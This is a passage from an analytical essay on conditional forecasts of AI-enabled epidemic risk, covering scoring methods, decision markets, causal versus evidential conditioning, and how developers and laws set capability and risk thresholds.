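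Even when the condition holds, the harm is so rare that scores barely differ. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, the squared error is 0.000009 for a forecast of 0.3% and 0.000225 for a forecast of 1.5%. The lower forecast scores better, but it usually would even if the true risk were 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic favours 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of only about 1.012, so it would take about 190 such years in a row to favour it by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour 1.5% by five to one, cancelling out about 130 of those years. These figures also assume that the risk stays the same for centuries, which nobody expects.

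A partial solution is to score people on related questions that resolve sooner and give more weight to the best forecasters. Parry and colleagues could do this with predictions about the trial. The 15 most accurate people gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, a small difference from the full sample's 0.3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Forecasters who were accurate about novices in a laboratory evidently still disagreed about epidemics, which also depend on how many people want to cause one.

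### Predicting what other forecasters will answer

Karger and colleagues propose a way to reward careful answers to questions that may never resolve. In reciprocal scoring, the organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams. Each team predicts the median answer of another team, and the organisers score it on how close it gets. If team B's median estimate of the risk of an epidemic, given a particular trial result, is 0.7%, team A scores well by predicting 0.6% and badly by predicting 5%. The organisers can calculate these scores within days, even if the trial never takes place.

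The method relies on an argument from game theory. The teams can't talk to each other, so a member of team A has to guess what thoughtful people will conclude after studying the same question. If the best clue is the evidence about the question itself, the member's best strategy is to study that evidence and report an honest estimate. The researchers also propose asking for an ordinary forecast alongside each reciprocal one. For questions that resolve, they can check whether people who predict their colleagues well also predict events well. They say the two kinds of accuracy have been highly correlated, at least in the short run.

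But forecasters could also score well without honest effort. Teams could collude, or everyone could save time by giving an obvious round number and expecting others to do the same. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make these strategies impractical or unattractive. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and recommend treating them warily, as imperfect stand-ins for scores based on actual outcomes.

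Good forecasters can share a mistake, which is a bigger problem for forecasts of AI harm. Before the Active Site results, a person who predicted that the panel's median for novices with models would be 27% would have earned a perfect reciprocal score, though the true figure was 5.2%. Likewise, if hypothetical questions lead everyone to exaggerate, the people who predict the exaggeration will score best. Someone who knows why the others are wrong gains nothing by saying so unless they expect the other team to know it too. Reciprocal scoring therefore discourages careless answers better than it corrects assumptions shared by a whole field.

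In a variation better suited to this section, organisers could ask people to predict the panel's median estimate after a specified trial result, and then survey the panel again if that result occurs. This question can be resolved even if no epidemic happens, and it directly concerns how much the panel will change its mind. It is still void if the trial finds something else, so regular trials would help. METR's post proposes running about two a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but according to the post, a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

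### Repeated forecasts from language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking language models for forecasts every week. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how four leading models estimate the probability of catastrophes, first without conditions and then assuming certain scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability. On 10 September, their median estimate was a 0.47% chance that by the end of 2030 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. They expected the leading score on the index six months later to be 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk was 1.42 times as high.

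This allows repeated comparisons of stated and actual changes. If the leading score in March 2027 is at that 75th percentile, the estimate should be about 0.67%, apart from the effect of other news. However, the project always uses the highest-scoring models, one per family, so some of the four will probably have been replaced by March. The comparison would then be between different forecasters, as it was with the two biology panels. Keeping the original models running alongside the new ones would avoid this.

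It is also unclear how well language models handle conditional questions. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected gradual improvement. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

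It is also experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to get around the scoring problem. Researchers can replay a game as many times as they like and count how often an outcome follows a given condition, so they can check even a forecast as low as 1.5% against an actual frequency. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but researchers may still learn from it how much accuracy forecasters lose when a question becomes conditional.

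Researchers could also run a better-controlled version of the experiment with the cards on language models. They could ask one copy of a model to suppose a test result and tell another copy that the result has occurred, with everything else identical. A person who answered both ways would remember the first answer, so Zhao and colleagues had to compare different people.

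## Passing a test as evidence of risk and as a cause of risk

When experts put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if a model passes a test, they are estimating the risk across the futures in which a model passes. A company deciding whether to release that model needs to know instead how much the risk would fall if it kept the model private. A test result could predict an epidemic without causing it, just as wet umbrellas can predict that a commuter will be late.

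### Observing, building and releasing

Suppose a company's new model might match a top team of virologists. A forecaster could estimate the probability of a large epidemic in three situations:

- The company tests the model, and it passes.
- The company gives the model the capability, and everything else in the world stays as it would have been.
- The company releases a model that already has the capability.

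Statisticians write the first probability as P(H|C) and the second as P(H|do(C)), where "do" marks something a person brings about rather than observes. For example, if the company removed virology papers from the training data, the model might fail the test, but AI elsewhere would advance just as fast, so the risk would not necessarily drop to P(H|not C). The third probability, P(H|C, do(release)), can differ from the second because a capable model that no outsider can use adds little risk unless someone steals it or an employee misuses it.

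Most surveys ask how likely harm would be if a model were observed to pass. Some respondents may instead estimate the effect of building a model that can pass, so the published medians could mix the two. A company using a capability threshold needs to know how its response to a pass would change the risk. Because it acts after seeing the result, it can take the pass as given and compare P(H|C, do(release)) with P(H|C, do(withhold)), or with the risk of releasing the model with stronger safeguards.

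### A pass that predicts harm without causing it

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of fast general progress in AI. Fast progress would make the company's model likely to pass the test. It would also make an epidemic more likely for reasons unrelated to this model, such as better biological design software and more models from other companies.

| | Fast progress | Slower progress |
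|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the model passes | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of an epidemic if the company releases the model | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Risk of an epidemic if the company withholds it | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Of 10,000 such futures, 2,000 have fast progress, and the model passes in 1,800 of them. It also passes in 800 of the 8,000 slower futures. Epidemics occur in 27 of the 1,800 fast-progress futures with a pass and, on average, in 1.6 of the 800 slower ones, so P(H|C) is 28.6/2,600, or about 1.10%. The model fails in the other 7,400 futures, of which 17.4 have epidemics, so P(H|not C) is about 0.24%.

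The baseline estimate is 0.46% and the estimate after a pass is 1.10%, so the risk ratio is 2.4. These answers are consistent with the rules of probability, and forecasters would be right to raise their estimates after a pass. But a company that withheld the model because of the 1.10% estimate would not prevent any harm.

Other numbers can produce a ratio as large as the one in the biology survey. Suppose fast progress has a 10% chance, and the risk is 2% with it and 0.1% without it. Suppose also that the model passes in 90% of futures with fast progress and 2% of those without. The baseline is then about 0.3% and the conditional forecast about 1.7%, again without the model causing any harm. A common cause probably doesn't explain the whole increase in the real survey, since a chatbot that can troubleshoot virus experiments would presumably help some attackers. But the survey can't show how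 much of the increase would remain if a company withheld its model.

The observation is still useful for other decisions. In the table's example, if faster vaccine production halved the risk whatever its source, it would prevent 0.55 percentage points of risk after a pass, compared with 0.12 after a fail. The 1.10% risk after a pass can therefore be a good reason to pay for vaccine factories even if it is no reason to withhold the model.

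Researchers can partly separate the two by asking respondents to hold the common cause fixed. If respondents assume fast progress, the risk in the example is 1.5% whether or not the model passes, so the risk ratio is 1. A real survey could specify the leading score on a general index of AI capability and vary only the virology result. However, the question writer has to guess the common causes and must not fix anything the capability itself changes. If respondents had to assume that the number of people able to make a virus stayed the same, they would leave out most of the harm a model could do.

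### Markets that are supposed to guide decisions

People who want to use betting markets to choose policies have argued about this problem for years. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea of "decision markets" on 25 April 1996, according to *My Best Idea* (2026) on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In these markets, traders bet on an outcome under each option, and bets on any option that isn't chosen are refunded. Hanson's *Futarchy* describes a version for governments, in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and a policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure.

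Because of the refund, traders need to predict only what will follow if the government adopts the policy, not whether it will. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) argues that this conditional forecast is exactly what a decision-maker needs. In its example, from an election in Maine, the probability that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary rose from 9% to 96% in a day after a scandal, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise in their chance of winning by 0.87, the rise in the probability that he would drop out, suggests that replacing Platner improved the party's chance by about 10 points.

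The post acknowledges its assumption that the news affected the Democrats' chances mainly through Platner's departure. If the scandal also hurt the party regardless of who ran, the gain from replacing Platner was larger than 10 points. Separate markets for each option would make the division unnecessary, but traders' prices would still reflect anything else a departure implied.

The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that conditional prediction markets measure correlation rather than causation. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. Forecasts conditional on a decision can mislead in the same way. Suppose Elon Musk is a slightly bad chief executive of Tesla, and the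 chair of the board is rumoured to hate him. If the chair fired Musk, traders would take the rumour more seriously and worry that the chair might damage the company in other ways. They could therefore predict a lower share price if Musk is fired, even though his departure itself would raise the price.

A model's release can also be evidence about the company that released it. A company that releases a model despite an alarming test result may be careless about security as well, and forecasters who reason this way would give a risk conditional on release that is higher than the risk the release itself causes.

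*Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised the objection in 2015, before this exchange, using an invented US election in which following the market leads to the wrong choice. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* describes it as the difference between "in worlds where thing happens" and "if I make thing happen".

### Whether it helps to let the market decide

Dynomight argues that promising to follow the market doesn't solve the problem, even if it keeps hidden motives from affecting the decision, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per ticket if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

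Coin A is the better choice given what everyone knows at the start, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that coin B always lands heads, they bid up its price, the organiser flips it, and the trader collects $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price falls and the trader gets a refund.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting platform Manifold, ran this market and announced that traders would learn the truth about coin B a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts that the price of coin B rose to about 90%. Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't fix the problem. No payout depends on what would have happened in the cases where a low price cancels the bets, so two traders whose beliefs about the coin differ only in those cases will bid the same amount.

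In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that coin B's price is badly biased, but says this happens because traders set the price before new information arrives, and someone decides only afterward. By the time Bailey's market closed, traders knew what coin B was and the prices were right. Dynomight had already prepared a second version, in which a random draw each day can close the market or reveal the coin, so the bias lasts until the end. To address this, Hanson proposes holding a new market just before each time someone might decide, with "wait" as one of the options.

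Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, states that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-maker uses information that market prices don't contain. Hanson therefore wants people with inside knowledge to trade, and organisers to announce clearly when the decision will happen. He also thinks the bias is rarely strong enough to reverse the market's advice.

The coin market's problem may be more common with AI. The Manifold article calls that market artificial, partly because real decisions seldom come just after a scheduled revelation, but a company that tests a model and then decides whether to release it follows that sequence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The risk of an epidemic is 1.5% if the company releases a dangerous model, 0.3% if it withholds a dangerous model, and 0.2% either way if the model is harmless. If the company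 tests the model and releases it only if it is harmless, a forecaster who answers before the test should put the risk at 0.2% if the company releases the model and 0.3% if it doesn't. These forecasts make withholding look slightly harmful, although withholding a dangerous model reduces the risk by 1.2 percentage points.

The article also reports that Manifold's traders used a decision market to choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors and won 4–3. This is very weak evidence that decision markets work, since a player who chose at random would win such a match half the time.

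### Predicting tomorrow's forecast, or tossing a coin

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander suggests another way to handle the order of events. Suppose there is a 25% chance of an oil strike before the next US election, which would add 5 percentage points to economic growth and help the Republicans win. With or without oil, growth would be 3 points higher under the Democrats. Ordinary conditional markets would show a gap of only 1.4 points, because a Republican victory is evidence of an oil strike. Alexander would add a second set of markets, in which traders predict what the first set will show on the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether oil was found, so the predicted prices differ by the full 3 points.

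In the example of fast progress, forecasters would predict the risk estimates they will give just before the release decision. By then they would know how fast AI was advancing and would give the same estimate for release and withholding, so the misleading gap would disappear. Alexander notes that the method doesn't remove the influence of facts that affect the decision but are still hidden from traders on the last day. A company's unpublished test results are one example.

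Randomising the decision also deals with hidden facts. Hanson imagines decision-makers who roll two dice and, if both show one, flip a coin to choose the policy. Prices that apply only when the coin is flipped can't reflect anyone's motives, because motives don't affect the coin. Since adopting policies at random is wasteful, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise approve. This gives good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased.

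Randomisation also affects traders' incentive to be honest. If the organisers always choose the option with the best price, traders can gain by misreporting their beliefs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that giving every option some chance of being chosen can remove the incentive to misreport. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes such a rule for choosing which scientific studies to repeat. If each study has a 5% chance of selection, the market multiplies the payouts on a selected study by 20 to make up for the 19 times in 20 when traders receive nothing. Commenters on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* discuss settling as few as one market in 1,000 and paying 1,000 times as much.

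No responsible company would release a dangerous model because of a coin toss, but a survey can get some of the benefit of randomization by asking respondents to imagine one. They can suppose that the company has seen the test result and then tosses a coin to decide whether to release the model, so they can't infer anything about the company from the decision. Nobody can score the resulting forecasts, but most conditional forecasts of catastrophe already have that defect.

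These remedies work for a release because somebody chooses whether it happens, but they can't be applied to the result of an honestly run test. A pass will always reveal something about how fast AI is advancing, and researchers can't remove that information by randomising. They can instead ask respondents to take it as given, along with the other public facts about AI at the time, and then ask what difference the release would make.

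### When the forecast includes the response

Even a forecaster who thinks only about causes has to predict what people will do after a pass. Suppose a capability would raise the annual risk from 0.2% to 1.5% if nobody reacted, but the company's policy requires safeguards that bring it down to 0.25%. A forecaster who trusts the company to follow its policy forecasts a 0.25% risk after a pass. An official could compare this with the original 0.2%, conclude that the capability is almost harmless, and scrap the policy, raising the risk to 1.5%. More effective safeguards would look even less necessary, because they would bring the two figures closer together.

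If the forecaster is only 80% sure that the company will follow its policy, the answer becomes 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 1.5%, or 0.5%. If the forecast drops to 0.25% a year later, the forecaster may just trust the company more, and the capability could be as dangerous as before. Bad news can even lower an estimate if the forecaster expects people to respond to it. In one version of the question, the worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study saw less risk of catastrophe if AI had already killed many people, possibly because they expected a government crackdown.

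A published forecast can change how people respond to a risk. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) mentions research on "performative" predictions, which influence the events they predict, such as an election forecast that voters react to. If a forecast of a 1.5% chance of an epidemic persuades governments to make DNA companies screen their orders, and no epidemic follows, the forecast may have been too high, or it may have helped prevent the epidemic.

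Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by asking forecasters for two estimates of the risk after a pass, one assuming only today's safeguards and one assuming specified new ones. In the example, the estimates would be 1.5% and 0.25%, which would show the official that the new safeguards prevent 1.25 percentage points of risk. An official who doubts that the company will comply can weight the two figures by how likely they think compliance is. The biology survey included this kind of comparison, and the experts' estimate dropped to 0.4% with safeguards.

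### Rivals, released weights and other complications

The assumption that nobody adds safeguards is itself evidence about the risk. If governments did nothing after a model passed a frightening test, officials might have examined the result and found it unconvincing, or they might have been too afraid of falling behind another country to act. The first explanation suggests a lower risk and the second a higher one. Respondents who assume different explanations will give different answers, so the question should specify the explanation, which could again be an imagined coin toss.

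How much risk a company prevents by withholding a model also depends on other developers. Suppose that the capability adds 1.3 percentage points of risk once any company offers it without safeguards, and that there is an 80% chance that a rival will do so almost immediately. A company that withholds its model then prevents only 0.2 × 1.3, or 0.26 points. If every company reasons this way, each may decide that withholding is hardly worthwhile, although together they could prevent all 1.3 points. A forecasting question meant to inform one company's policy should therefore leave the other companies' behavior open, while one meant to inform a law should be conditional on all companies complying.

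One company's pass is also evidence about its rivals, whose models will probably pass soon too. A pass can therefore raise the estimated risk and lower the estimated benefit of withholding that one model. If the company does withhold it, rivals may follow its example or rush to take its customers. Forecasters should include these responses because the decision would cause them.

If people can already download the weights of a model with the same capability, withholding another model prevents little harm, and safeguards on company-run models won't stop anyone who uses the downloaded copy. A forecasting question should therefore specify whether such a model exists and whether "release" includes publishing the weights.

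A question that took all this into account might read:

> Suppose that in 2027 a company's unreleased model passes a named test. The top score on a named index of general AI capability is what you currently expect for that date, and no open-weight model has passed the test. The company tosses a coin. On heads, it offers the model to the public through its website with today's safeguards, and on tails, it gives no outsider access before 2029. Other companies and governments respond as you would expect in each case. What is the probability that a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people begins in 2028 if the coin lands heads, and what is it if the coin lands tails?

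Most forecasters would probably give two answers much closer together than 0.3% and 1.5%, because rivals could release similar models in either case. A forecaster who gave identical answers would be saying that this company can't reduce the risk of an epidemic in 2028 by withholding its model, however alarming the test result.

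## Using conditional forecasts to place a threshold

A developer that plans to tighten safeguards once its models reach a certain level of capability has to choose that level. Conditional forecasts can inform the choice if they cover several possible results of the same test. One rule is to place the threshold where the forecast risk reaches a limit set in advance. Another is to place it where safeguards would prevent enough harm to justify their drawbacks.

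### A limit on risk

Parry and colleagues collected predictions of the result of Active Site's trial, along with forecasts for a repeat of it. The forecasts for the repeat provide three points on a curve. Suppose a government decides that the risk of a large human-caused outbreak should not exceed 0.5% a year. The table shows where that limit falls on the curve, and where it would fall if the forecasters' estimates had been half or twice as high.

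| Novices with models who succeed | Median annual risk | If all estimates were halved | If all estimates were doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.65% | 2.6% |
| **Success rate at which risk reaches 0.5%** | **15%** | **37.5%** | **below 5%** |

The first answer comes from drawing a straight line between the survey's estimates. A risk of 0.5% is halfway between 0.3% and 0.7%, so it corresponds to a success rate of 15%, halfway between 5% and 25%. Halving the estimates raises that rate to 37.5%, halfway between 25% and 50%. Doubling them puts the risk above 0.5% even at the lowest success rate the survey asked about.

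A factor of two is a small error in this field. At least a quarter of the same forecasters had first put the risk at 1% or more, which is over the limit even without help from models. The straight line is also an assumption, since the risk might stay near 0.3% until 20% of novices succeed and then jump. The survey didn't ask about enough levels of success to rule this out.

The curve is an estimate of a matter of fact, however uncertain, but setting the limit and choosing to count outbreaks and not other harms are value judgments. Using the median forecast is partly a value judgment too, because a more cautious government might prefer the 75th percentile of forecasters' risk estimates.

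### Why added risk is the better measure

The 0.5% limit covers every human-caused outbreak, including accidents in laboratories that have never used a language model. If forecasters learned that such accidents were more common than they had thought, they might raise all three estimates by 0.3 percentage points. The risk would then be 0.6% even if models gave novices no help, and the rule would require safeguards on a model that doesn't help them. If laboratories became safer instead, the rule would allow models to add more risk than before.

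Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger. On the curve, the added risk is the risk at a given success rate minus the risk at 5% success, where models give novices no large advantage. It is 0.4 points at 25% success and 1 point at 50%. A limit of 0.2 points puts the threshold at 15% success, as before, but this threshold is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Halving all the estimates moves it to 25%, doubling them moves it to 10%, and adding 0.3 points to each doesn't move it. The subtraction assumes that models cause the whole increase, although a high success rate could also be a sign of dangerous progress elsewhere.

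Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide what to compare the new risk with. If a developer compares each year's model with the previous year's, it can add 0.19 points of risk a year for five years, 0.95 points in total, without exceeding a limit of 0.2. Measuring from a fixed date prevents this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has a threshold for AI that could replace scarce weapons specialists, which compares the risk with that in a world that has only the best models of 2023.

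Rivals' models create a similar problem, because a developer that includes them in the comparison can argue that its own model adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. To address this, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers both the risk that the company's systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A limit on the second risk would be harder to evade by pointing to competitors.

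A limit for one company and one kind of attack should also be only a fraction of the risk that society would accept from AI as a whole. Five companies that each add 0.2 points could together add a full point. Koessler and colleagues give an example from rocket launches. US rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum of the three.

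### Weighing harm against the cost of safeguards

A limit on risk does not reflect the burden of staying below it. The alternative is to require safeguards only if they prevent more harm than they cause. In the biology survey, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, which meant at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year.

Comparing deaths with costs requires putting a monetary value on deaths. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. At that rate, 1,200 deaths are worth $10 billion. Safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk, about the share they removed in the survey's influenza scenario, would be worthwhile if they cost less than $9 billion a year.

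The same calculation can place a threshold on the novice-trial curve. Suppose safeguards cost $3 billion a year, an invented figure that includes the value of the legitimate research they obstruct, and again remove nine-tenths of the added risk. An outbreak with 100,000 deaths does about $830 billion of harm at Righetti's rate. The safeguards break even when the added risk reaches 0.4 percentage points, because 0.9 × 0.4% × $830 billion is about $3 billion. The curve reaches that level of added risk at 25% success, so the threshold is 25%.

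But 100,000 is the lowest death toll that was enough for an outbreak to count in the forecasting question. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic started by an individual or small group is 2.5 million deaths. At that size, the safeguards break even at an added risk of 0.016 points, and the threshold drops to about 6% success. The size of a typical epidemic therefore matters more here than a doubling of its probability, but the published forecasts don't include it.

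This rule needs more inputs than a limit on risk does. A developer or regulator has to estimate the added risk, the average harm, the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and what the safeguards cost. They also have to make value judgments about how much a life is worth and how much weight to give future generations. Benefits are hard to measure too. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators adopted a ratio of benefits to deaths that was used in aviation, and measured the benefits by company revenue. Revenue would leave out much of what AI might contribute to basic science.

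A regulator can combine the two rules by setting two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, companies have to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

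### How developers place their thresholds

Anthropic's policy contains versions of both rules, stated without numbers. One of its capability thresholds is AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose models reach this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This limits added risk, but the policy doesn't specify how large an increase would be significant. The policy also requires regular risk reports to explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks.

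Some of the thresholds contain numbers, but these describe capabilities. For example, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic's policy gives no probability of catastrophe at that rate.

Anthropic (2026) says on its page about the policy's history that the risk reports "quantify risk", but the overall grades in the February report are phrases such as "very low but not negligible". A footnote about sabotage by AI systems comes closest to a number, giving a relative increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase". Without a baseline, this risk ratio of at least 1.5 doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

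The February report cites a conditional estimate in a footnote to its discussion of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic describes Righetti's work there as preliminary analysis suggesting that AI could materially increase the likelihood of such attacks. It uses the work to explain why the danger deserves priority, but does not derive a threshold from it.

Murray and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that frameworks such as those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for capabilities, not for the resulting risks. According to Righetti, OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as $100 billion in damage, and the capabilities in Righetti's scenario would meet that definition. This conclusion assumes that the $100 billion is an expected annual loss. If it is the size of a single disaster, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cause eight times that much damage, however unlikely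 it was.

### What the law requires

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes developers' policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. It also notes that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was meant to keep catastrophic risk at an "acceptable level". This is the language of a risk threshold, which the laws have adopted only in part.

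California's law specifies how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, as Anthropic's policy mentions, but is much vaguer about how probable it must be. In a legislative proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition in line with California's, under which a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". One official might consider an epidemic risk material only if it reached 1% a year, while another might set the minimum at 0.1%. The proposal would apply to developers whose computing power and either revenue or research spending exceed certain levels, and it suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

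The EU's AI Act also uses computing power to identify the models that need closer attention. Koessler and colleagues point out that the Act requires measures against the most serious risks to be proportionate and to take account of both severity and probability. This requirement gives developers a reason to estimate probabilities, but it doesn't set a maximum. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI emphasises modelling the paths to harm, according to Murray and colleagues, and covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Conditional forecasts could supply numbers for these models of harm.

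### Whether forecasts could justify the choice

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 15% success in a trial of novices and cites the forecasts as its justification. Its argument has four premises:

- The trial measures a capability that would matter in a real attack.
- The forecasts are informative enough to distinguish 15% from other levels.
- The limit of 0.2 points of added risk is legitimate.
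- The threshold leaves enough time to act.

### What the test measures

A laboratory trial is closer to an attack than a written test is. Most of the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that success on the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus, but nobody can responsibly check that judgment by asking novices to make the virus.

Anthropic's own tests show how hard it is to infer the risk of a real attack from a test score. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and people with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5, but every participant made critical errors. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2.8 as this test's threshold for stronger safeguards, but it applied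 them to Opus 4 because it could no longer comfortably rule out the need for them.

Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from such results how much Claude would help a real attacker over several months. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about the importance of practical know-how, and the tests use safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Anthropic gives even less weight to the virology test from the biology survey when making decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on that test, more than twice the experts' average, but Anthropic reports the score only to show the trend.

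There may also be no trial result for the model in question. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, to decide whether they need the stronger safeguards. If automated tests show that a model's general capabilities at least match those of Opus 4, Anthropic applies those safeguards without a trial. This is cautious, but a developer that did the same would not know whether its best model would reach 15% in a trial.

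### How finely the forecasts distinguish levels

Every group of forecasters estimated higher risk at higher success rates, which supports setting a threshold somewhere on the curve. Judging by the median forecasts, waiting until half of novices succeed would mean accepting about one percentage point of added risk.

Choosing 15% over 10% or 25% requires much more precise forecasts. A twofold error in the forecasts would move the threshold to 10% or 25%, and nobody has shown that they are more accurate than that. In the original trial, the same people's forecasts of novices' success with models were about five times too high. Making each person's answers consistent would not correct that kind of error.

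Righetti's estimates offer a rough comparison. On the novice-trial curve, a 10-point rise in the success rate adds 0.2 points of risk. In Righetti's model, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus, which adds 0.85 points. The reviewers' median estimates imply 0.5 points. These estimates don't contradict the curve, because Righetti's scenario is more alarming than the trial: the virus is as complex as influenza, and AI also helps to plan the attack. But if the risk in that scenario rose in proportion to the success rate, an increase of only 2 to 4 points in success would reach the limit of 0.2 points. A developer would need to know which scenario its trial resembled before it could defend a threshold of 15%.

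### Who may set the limit

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose an acceptable level of risk. A regulator can copy the limits used in other industries, compare costs and benefits, or look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. Most regulators appear to copy limits, but these differ greatly between industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British body accepts a probability of 1 in a million a year in the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss office requires 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

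Both limits are far stricter than the one in the example. An added risk of 0.2 percentage points is 1 in 500 a year, and the outbreak could kill a hundred times as many people. On the novice-trial curve, an added risk of 1 in a million corresponds to one extra success among 20,000 novices, which no feasible trial could detect. Copying even the British limit would therefore require safeguards for practically any uplift. A looser limit might be reasonable if AI has much greater benefits, but somebody would have to argue for that openly.

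Forecasters can't decide how much risk is acceptable, because being good at estimating the risk of an epidemic doesn't give them the authority to accept it on others' behalf. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and mention public consultation, which the US nuclear regulator used in the 1980s. At present, developers decide. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's policy make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

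The February report concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. That may be true, but a company has an interest in concluding that its survival is good for the world, so a limit set by someone else would be easier to defend.

### Whether there is time to act

A threshold set at the point where the risk becomes unacceptable is too late if safeguards take time to build. Suppose the risk reaches its limit at 15% success, the success rate is rising by 10 points a year, and safeguards take six months. The developer then has to start building them when the success rate reaches 10%. At the pace the forecasters expected, about 1 point a year, a margin of half a point would be enough. But Parry and colleagues note that progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, so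 a margin based on the forecast pace could be far too small.

The test takes time as well. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in 2026, by which time developers had released better models. Anthropic's early policy dealt with such delays by requiring a fixed buffer, measured in computing power, between the tested model and the threshold. The company dropped this requirement in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

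Another solution is to count models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers the rate of progress the company expects as well as the rate it has observed. On 10 November 2026, it said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold, based on expected future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document about Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says the model probably hasn't met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research, while the earlier document concerns a particular model.

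Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Whether or not the earlier decision contributed to the pause, a threshold that includes expected models can take effect before the dangerous model exists. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation the way they could check a test score.

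The safeguards also have to work once the threshold triggers them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover those chats until April 2026. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but a forecast that assumed the filters covered every conversation would still have relied on a false assumption.

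### Letting estimates inform the threshold

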